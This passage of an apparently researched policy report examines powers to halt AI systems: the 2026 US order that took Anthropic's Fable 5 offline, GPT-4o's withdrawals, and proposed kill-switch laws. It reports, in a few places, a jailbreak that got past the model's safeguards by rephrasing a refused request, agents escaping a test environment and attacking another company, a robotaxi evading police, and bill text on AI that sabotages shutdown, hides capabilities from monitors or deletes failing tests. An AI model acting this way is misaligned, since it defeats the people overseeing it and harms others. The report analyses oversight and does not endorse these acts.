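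| Dismiss Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic's board, with four of seven seats for the Trust | Board's judgement | Founders and employees can overrule the Trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | No | None known |
| Pause training at Anthropic (withdrawn) | Anthropic | Capabilities ahead of safeguards | Anthropic's board, which did so in February 2026 | No announced use | Yes, from October 2024 until the withdrawal at least |
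| Withhold a Google DeepMind model | Internal governance bodies | Inadequate safety case | Google | No announced use | None known |
| Pause development at Microsoft | Microsoft | Risk it can't sufficiently reduce | Microsoft | No announced use | None known |
| Shut down a Microsoft model (draft code) | Authorised people | Their instruction | Microsoft, by revising the draft | Not yet in force | None known |

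The pause promises set a rough condition for resuming work, which is that the safeguards are adequate. Jennings's terms set no condition for resuming after a halt by OpenAI's committee. Public rules have similar gaps. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop and none fully specified when operation may resume.

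### What formal authority leaves out

Charters and filings can prove that a power is weak, but not that it is strong. A reader of Anthropic's charter last summer could work out that the Trust's directors would lose a tied vote on a release. But a reader of OpenAI's bylaws could not have predicted the staff's revolt.

Suppliers are easier to study, because they put many of their terms in writing. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google holds 13.4 per cent, in shares that carry almost no votes. But Zinner notes that suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. The chipmaker AMD, for example, may invest up to another $2.5 billion as its chips reach delivery and deployment milestones. A pause that delayed the chips would presumably delay the money. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't mean any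 supplier has used them as pressure.

Going by the same figures, Anthropic would not have to reverse a short pause for lack of money. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, and the share sale brought in about $117 billion after costs, enough to cover that year's commitments even if all revenue ceased. A pause in training would cost less at first, because the company could go on selling its existing models. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, since its commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Even in a short pause, investors and employees who hold its shares could lose a great deal if the price fell, and they might react before they knew how short the pause would be.

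## Deployed AI systems that were stopped

Company documents specify who may halt an AI system, but not how often anyone does. Perez's incident study gives a partial answer. The AI Incident Database had recorded 1,480 incidents by May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

The models read the same reports on each incident and answered without seeing each other's work. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which excluded 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. They agreed on what had stopped it in about 80 per cent of the incidents. Perez settled some of the disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had set beforehand.

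Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80 per cent. Perez decided the closest cases against his own argument, and deciding them the other way would raise the figure to about 86 per cent. But he uses a strict definition, under which a stop has to interrupt the harm. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall and went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop.

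Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies' own decisions, 58 from agencies, 41 from courts and 34 from infrastructure providers. A system resisted a stop in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. The data end before July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems.

### What was missing

In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was possible but nobody had put it in place. Perez sorted these by whether legal authority or technology was missing.

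| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The legal share was only 14 per cent for AI agents, which here include self-driving cars and patrol robots. A new legal power to order a halt would do little good without a way to carry out the order in time.

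The high legal shares in the table depend heavily on one coding rule. Perez had the models classify harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because victims mainly lacked a right to have it taken down. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technological gaps instead, the overall legal share would fall from 80 per cent to about 41 per cent. The models also often classified cases differently when a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to. Such a case could be read as the company failing to use a stop it had, or as nobody having the authority to make it act.

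The 80 per cent figure is also not the rate at which attempts to stop AI fail, because the database collects things that went wrong and is unlikely to include a stop that prevented harm. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the two models had agreed and changed five, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they were right.

Because the coding ends when the system stops, finding a collapse means following individual cases further.

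### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially dangerous help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, they gave the model code with security flaws and asked it to review the code for them. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and that they urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. At least five other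 companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., a source at the company told Axios, the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. The deadline passed with the models still online. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models. Some later accounts, such as the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say the 90-minute deadline came in the letter. The order of events matters because Anthropic resisted an informal demand but obeyed a formal order in under five hours.

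The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. It cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics.

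The order concerned foreigners, and under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign users in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone worldwide but kept its older models available.

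### The argument over the danger

That night, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

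*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side, as told by White House adviser David Sacks. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that gave users a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when the company refused. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

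Officials had other reasons for distrust. Axios reports that a few weeks earlier they had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The National Security Agency was pressing for controls even before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The letter's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence, which fits the earlier concern about foreign access at least as well as it fits Amazon's discovery.

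The public evidence about the bypass favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws in the company's own tests. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic chose to read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. The government has published no technical findings that would let outsiders check its view.

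Anthropic had also given the government a chance to object before the release. It had tested Fable's safeguards with US and British officials, and says the US explicitly approved the release. If so, the danger that officials saw on 12 June was either new to them or something they had missed in testing.

### How the government decided

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve a letter telling a company it must apply for one (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department handled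 such assessments.

His answer may not settle whether the department followed the law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two legal grounds. The first lets Commerce require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The second lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, says the statute requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies a technology for control.

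Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still found the legal framework plausible, but another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

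### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

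Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Lutnick cited when lifting the controls: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

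Anthropic went further in its own announcement, offering designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.

Outside opinion was mostly against the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a French presidential candidate, Bruno Retailleau, warning that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". CEPA concluded that the kill switch had "boomeranged" by hurting people who used the models to defend networks.

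More people seemed to defend the power itself than this use of it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the White House needs to be able to demand a model's removal for a good reason, and deserves some deference if it declares an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. But he doesn't think the supposed bypass was a bypass.

### Why it was not a collapse

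The order set off a strong reaction, and the government lifted it within three weeks. The case fails to meet at least one of the criteria for collapse, and probably two, so its similarity to the OpenAI board's experience in 2023 is superficial.

Whether the stated concern was resolved depends on what officials meant by it. If they were worried about Amazon's technique, the new classifier dealt with it. If they were worried about diversion to foreign military intelligence, Lutnick said he was satisfied, at least about the first group of users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter of 26 June said the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. The concern remains open only on the broadest reading, that nobody should be able to bypass the safeguards. Officials had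 reportedly demanded this, and Anthropic still considers it impossible.

The order clearly caused the pressure against it, including the open letter and the lawsuit. It is harder to tell whether that pressure caused the reversal. Several outlets suggested that industry criticism and fear of foreign rivals had moved the government, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* points out that this is analysis, not an official explanation. The staged return, with a repair before the general release, is what one would expect if the conditions mattered, but a government looking for a respectable way to reverse the order might have done the same.

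The last part of the test is the clearest. Lutnick kept his office and his power, and Anthropic accepted closer supervision. In September Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

This case differed from 2023 largely in what the target could do. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic could not move its business beyond the reach of US law, and no outsider could offer to pay its penalties and keep the models running. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that open hostility with the government could have endangered the sale. Mowshowitz thought the company would plausibly win in court but was in no position to sue.

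### Signs that the power grew

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Altman said the process was not quite optimal. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

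OpenAI gave way without a formal order, which suggests that the first use of the power had made it more credible. In the game-theory terms used earlier, a company deciding whether to resist now had reason to think the government less likely to retreat. Kessler made the same point when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

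But OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Perez traces the government's influence over that release to voluntary testing agreements dating from August 2024. President Trump had also signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government before release. Delaying a launch by two weeks costs much less than recalling a product, so OpenAI's consent is weaker evidence than a second successful recall would be.

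The influence seemed to last. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) carries the report and also quotes a White House official, who denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

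By then many commentators thought that the United States had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation had made this argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's limited release, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". The left-leaning Center for American Progress agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and wrote that the administration had reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. If these writers are right, the government gained in practice a mandatory licensing power that its own executive order disclaims.

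Agreement across the political spectrum makes the claim more believable, but outsiders can't check it because nobody has published the rules. Influence that rests on companies' expectations could also shrink quickly. A court could rule that remote access is not an export, which would remove the main legal threat behind the requests. Foreign customers might switch to other suppliers, so a US order would reach fewer people.

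The growth of the power does not necessarily mean that officials used it well. R Street, a free-market think tank, warns that the order has become a standing tool that any administration could use against a company it finds inconvenient, without demonstrating harm. Officials who win on weak evidence have less reason to gather strong evidence next time.

Nobody has yet used the power against a model that people had long depended on. Fable had been public for three days when the letter arrived. Few hospitals or banks could have rebuilt their work around it in that time, and Anthropic's older models were still available.

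### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which it had released in May 2024, from the ChatGPT menu. It wanted to replace a confusing list of models with a single system that would choose for the user. People who relied on GPT-4o for work or company protested at once. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have the model back, and the next week he promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

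OpenAI reversed the withdrawal under pressure that the withdrawal itself had plainly caused. But it had not claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous, so the only concern left unresolved was a cluttered menu. OpenAI also remained able and willing to withdraw the model. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and it went ahead even though users protested again.

One difference was that subscribers got fifteen days' notice, which may not be what they understood by "plenty", but in August they had got none. They had also had six months to try the alternatives. OpenAI said that it had used their complaints to make its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how attached people were to the model, because users of the free version could no longer choose it, and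 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

Keeping GPT-4o had also become more costly because several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged relatives to kill themselves. OpenAI cited low use, not safety, as its reason for retiring the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the lawsuits influenced the decision.

When a developer is known to have given in to one protest, users should be more willing to protest again, and GPT-4o's users had good reason to think that OpenAI might give in a second time. OpenAI held out because most users had moved to other models, which made holding out easier. The first reversal had given them time to move. A developer facing an urgent danger could not wait six months for users to switch.

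## Bills and laws on government shutdown orders

The US government took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 under an export law that Congress had not written for that purpose. Some lawmakers now want a power designed for stopping AI. They gained an example to cite in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Klaassen and Frazier report that after that summer's incidents, half of American adults thought AI development should be paused.

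No one is known to have used the powers compared here to stop a model, so the evidence consists of the texts and how legislators treated them. The texts can reveal gaps. For example, if a text sets no condition for restarting, the official who issues the first order will have to invent one while people demand their service back. Reading the text can't show whether the official would withstand that pressure. Opposition to a bill is also a poor guide to later resistance, because defying an order is illegal, unlike lobbying against a bill.

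### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), which Ted Lieu introduced in the House of Representatives in July, applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It covers companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

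- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

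Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is so broad that it might cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished. A Secretary would therefore usually have an incident to cite, but a company could argue in court that Congress never meant the law to cover something so minor.

The trigger is also narrow in that the incident must already have happened. If testers found that a model could help people make a biological weapon, the Secretary would have to wait until someone used it that way, unless the model had also hidden the ability. The trigger also would not cover the fear behind the June export-control order, that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models.

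The bill excludes events during structured testing, which it defines as requiring a "controlled environment." An agent that escapes from a test has presumably left that environment, but a company might argue that the whole episode was part of the test. A model used only internally may also fall outside the bill, which applies only if the company makes the technology available to others.

#### What the Secretary could order

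Companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. An order could require any of these steps but would have to be proportionate to the incident.

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the people who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures could make a stop much more likely to last, because a hospital that can switch to last year's model has much less reason to join a campaign against the order. But the Secretary could decide not to require them. They are also meant for when there is a credible risk of an incident, while the power to issue orders begins only after an incident has occurred, so it is unclear who could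 impose them in time to prevent one.

A company that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. The larger penalty comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company that earns more than that from the system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines, and the largest AI developers earn several times as much. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which is a stronger threat because a company that then defied a judge would risk being held in contempt.

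#### Challenging an order

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

The bill doesn't prevent that court from suspending an order while it considers the case. American courts can normally do this if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm, and if the public interest allows it. This is probably the easiest way to undo a first order, especially if the Secretary explained it badly. A court suspended the first deepwater drilling moratorium in 2010 partly because it was so broad. The bill requires a report to Congress on the reasons for an order but sets no deadline. It does not expressly require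 the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. A company that couldn't persuade officials that its model was safe might quietly lobby them to change a definition so that the law no longer applied to the company or the model. The model could then return to use with the safety concern unresolved.

The bill sets no conditions for restarting a system and doesn't require anyone to rehearse a shutdown. The department could add both requirements when it writes the rules, but it doesn't have to. It must publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary.

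Another clause weakens the incentive to test, because a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose engineers move part of a system to new servers and forget to update the shutdown program, so half the system keeps running on the day of the order. The company has only just discovered the defect, so it has 30 days to fix it without a fine. If it had tested the switch the previous spring, it would have discovered the defect then, and the 30 days would have run out long before the order.

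The bill was still in committee at the end of November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Lieu or another member would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Britain's last-resort powers

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), or new clause 12 (NC12), had eleven other sponsors, including two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent.

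NC12 would let a cabinet minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that runs in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

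NC12 would let the government act before anyone was hurt, as would three of the American bill's four triggers. But it requires a compromised network, so a model that gave someone instructions for making a weapon would not qualify unless it had also affected a network. NC12 also lacks the American bill's gentler measures, so a minister could only turn a system off or leave it on. The minister might hesitate to turn off a whole data centre that also served banks and hospitals.

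#### Exercises, restarts and the courts

NC12 covers both matters missing from the American bill. Data centres used for AI would have to hold regular emergency exercises to make sure they could receive and carry out an order. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before restarting. The clause doesn't specify how often to hold exercises, whether anything must be switched off during one, or who decides whether the steps to prevent a recurrence are good enough.

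The operators, not the minister, would be required to hold exercises. An exercise could therefore reveal a broken phone line or a technician without the right password, but not how the minister would respond if the head of the health service called and asked to have the system turned back on.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order and try to arrange a debate in both houses. That would put the reasons on record, so people could later check whether anyone had resolved the concern. The debate would also give opponents a date to organise around. A minister who expected to lose it might lift the order the day before, and nothing in NC12 would prevent this.

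Sobel's text makes it a crime to break the rules on preparation, such as the duty to hold exercises, but does not expressly make it a crime to ignore a shutdown order. Ministers could add a duty to obey one in regulations. They could also give themselves power to close premises and switch systems off directly. If they used that power, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements, or to award compensation. Compensation would give operators less reason to resist, but a minister facing a large payout might be slower to act.

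NC12 allows ministers to create the power through regulations but does not require them to, so the power would not exist as soon as the bill passed. A government that disliked the idea could accept the clause and never write the regulations.

#### From the Commons to the Lords

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June, along with dozens of other proposals, and sent the bill to the Lords without it. The debate came four days after the American order against Anthropic. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited that order as evidence that a foreign government's decision could disrupt British services.

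In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a stronger version, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It extends the duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, as well as data centre operators, and sets a maximum prison sentence of two years for breaking the rules.

Adding the new penalties shifted the numbering of later paragraphs by one, but the August text still uses the old numbers in its cross-references. As written, the duty to tell an operator about its right to go to the High Court refers to the paragraph on prison sentences instead of the one on switching systems off. The error would be easy to fix before the bill became law, but if it remained, an operator's lawyers could use it to challenge the first order.

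At the start of September, peers publicly called for a kill switch for powerful AI systems, describing it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). On 4 September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). A week later, the government rejected the kill switch. The Cabinet Office said that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes a BBC report. The BBC thought the proposal was unlikely to become law because the government opposed it.

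The Cabinet Office is right that a British shutdown order would do nothing to stop an attack launched from abroad with a model that runs abroad. But its argument is much weaker if the danger comes from Britain's own use of a model. If an AI system that helps run the electricity grid malfunctioned, switching it off in Britain would help a great deal, even if the same model kept running in Texas.

Relocation is a more serious problem, because a company could serve British users from a data centre in another country. The Lords version covers such a company, but the threat of prison does little to deter executives who never visit Britain. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a related criticism, that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology. MPs had already voted 255 to 77 against requiring a government strategy to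 reduce that dependence, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

In October the government proposed its own AI clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* explains that the clause would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes wide powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. In both accounts, the clause is mainly about inspection and testing, not shutdown.

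Smith objects that the government introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny, and worries that it will discourage companies from offering their best models in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, compared with the United States. A company can therefore legally put pressure on a smaller country by launching there late or not at all.

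The bill has not yet become law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords will take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, which must bring it to a halt in a safe state. This power belongs to the people who use the system, such as hospital staff, not to the government.

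Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, where the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make the promises binding and close the case. This could resolve the concern without a recall, but the Commission might also accept weak promises if it worried more about losing access to the model than about the model's risks. A recall covers only the European market, so the company could keep running the model elsewhere.

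The table compares these three texts, using the Lords version of the British clause.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | UK last-resort powers | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Proposed; in committee at last report | Proposed; opposed by the government | Law |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe an AI-related network compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Commission considers it necessary and appropriate |
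| Who orders | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State | European Commission |
| What they can order | Anything from suspending accounts to full shutdown | Shutdown of a data centre or AI system | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Up to two years in prison for breaking the preparation rules | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
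| Review | Petition within 48 hours; federal appeals court | High Court, if the minister enforces directly | EU courts |
| Restart conditions | None | Incident report and steps to prevent a recurrence | None |
| Duty to rehearse | None | Regular emergency exercises | None |

### California and federal override

California's legislature tried to require a shutdown capability two years before Lieu's bill. SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, including halting the training itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing in his veto message that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The state's later law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks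 and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a state shutdown power is vulnerable in a way that a federal one is not. Congress could cancel a California shutdown power, and perhaps an order already in force, without examining whether the model was dangerous. A company that had lost in a California court would therefore have good reason to lobby Congress.

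Anthropic has circulated a confidential draft federal bill that would override some state laws, and Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

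Going to court first takes time and requires evidence that officials may not yet have. But a judge can act within hours in an emergency, and an order approved by a judge from the start should be harder to reverse. The company couldn't claim that an official had acted on a rumour, and defying the order would be contempt from the first day. Lieu's bill gets a model offline sooner, but leaves the court fight until afterwards. The more serious weakness of Anthropic's draft is the word "imminent", since a danger that officials expect to develop over six months might not qualify until it was too late to prevent.

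### Voluntary testing and a compulsory wait

Executive Order 14,409, the June 2026 order behind the government's voluntary testing framework, created no power to stop a model. It called for access to leading models up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. A company that refused to delay a release could quote that disclaimer in public, but it would be less useful in court because executive orders normally state that they create no enforceable rights. This president or the next could also revoke the order without Congress.

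In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes much stronger rules. He wants legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and he would let the government block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

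Unlike every other power described here, the compulsory wait would not need anyone to order it. It would begin when a company had a much stronger model and end on a fixed date, so no official would need the courage to act or have to prove that the model was dangerous. This is close to the binding rule that Kydland and Prescott recommend. People could still dispute what counts as "much stronger", and a company losing ground to a foreign rival would lobby to shorten the wait. The wait would also end on schedule even if testers found a danger on day 89, which is presumably why Amodei wants the power to block training as well.

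His plan is not yet law, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has criticized it as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it was supposed to control.

### Why an order should be possible to undo

Officials can be wrong, and a shutdown can do great harm. The public evidence about the bypass that led to the June export-control order mostly favoured Anthropic. A government could also use a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked, or threaten to use it to extract favours. A company that could not appeal to a court might give in even if its model was safe.

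The system for sending shutdown orders is also a risk. In the June debate, British MPs talked about kill switches mainly as a weapon that others might use against them. One said Norway and Denmark had found that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches, which could have disabled whole public transport networks. A line from a minister's office to every AI data centre in Britain would be a tempting target for the same reason, and NC12 would require that line to be secure.

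Officials should need less evidence to order a shutdown when the possible harm is large compared with the cost of the shutdown. Suppose a shutdown costs users and the company C a day, and prevents harm of H a day if the danger is real. If the danger has a probability p of being real, the shutdown is worthwhile when pH > C. If the shutdown costs $50 million a day and the possible harm is $10 billion a day, a probability above 0.5 per cent is enough. If the possible harm is only $100 million a day, the probability must be above 50 per cent. Keeping an order in force during an appeal therefore makes sense for a possible catastrophe, but makes much less sense for some of the minor events that Lieu's definition might cover.

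A court can also reverse an order without causing a collapse. If the judges hear the evidence and find that the danger was never real, they have resolved the concern. If they suspend the order because the Secretary misread the law, the danger may remain, and the outcome depends on whether the Secretary issues a better order. Lobbying, relocation and a minister's loss of nerve can all end a stop without anyone re-examining the evidence.

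Lieu's bill handles the first week of an appeal well, because the model stays off while the Secretary has five days to reconsider. The bill sets no deadline for the court after that. If the judges neither suspended a mistaken order nor ruled quickly, people could lose access to a harmless system for months.

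## Stop powers in markets, treaties and regulation

Nobody has yet used the proposed AI shutdown laws, but stock exchanges, treaty bodies and safety regulators have ordered stops for decades. Four of these stop powers ran into serious trouble on first or early use: China's stock-market circuit breaker, the European Union's deficit procedure, the authority of a regional court in southern Africa and the US moratorium on deepwater drilling. American circuit breakers and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX fared better.

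### China's four-day circuit breaker

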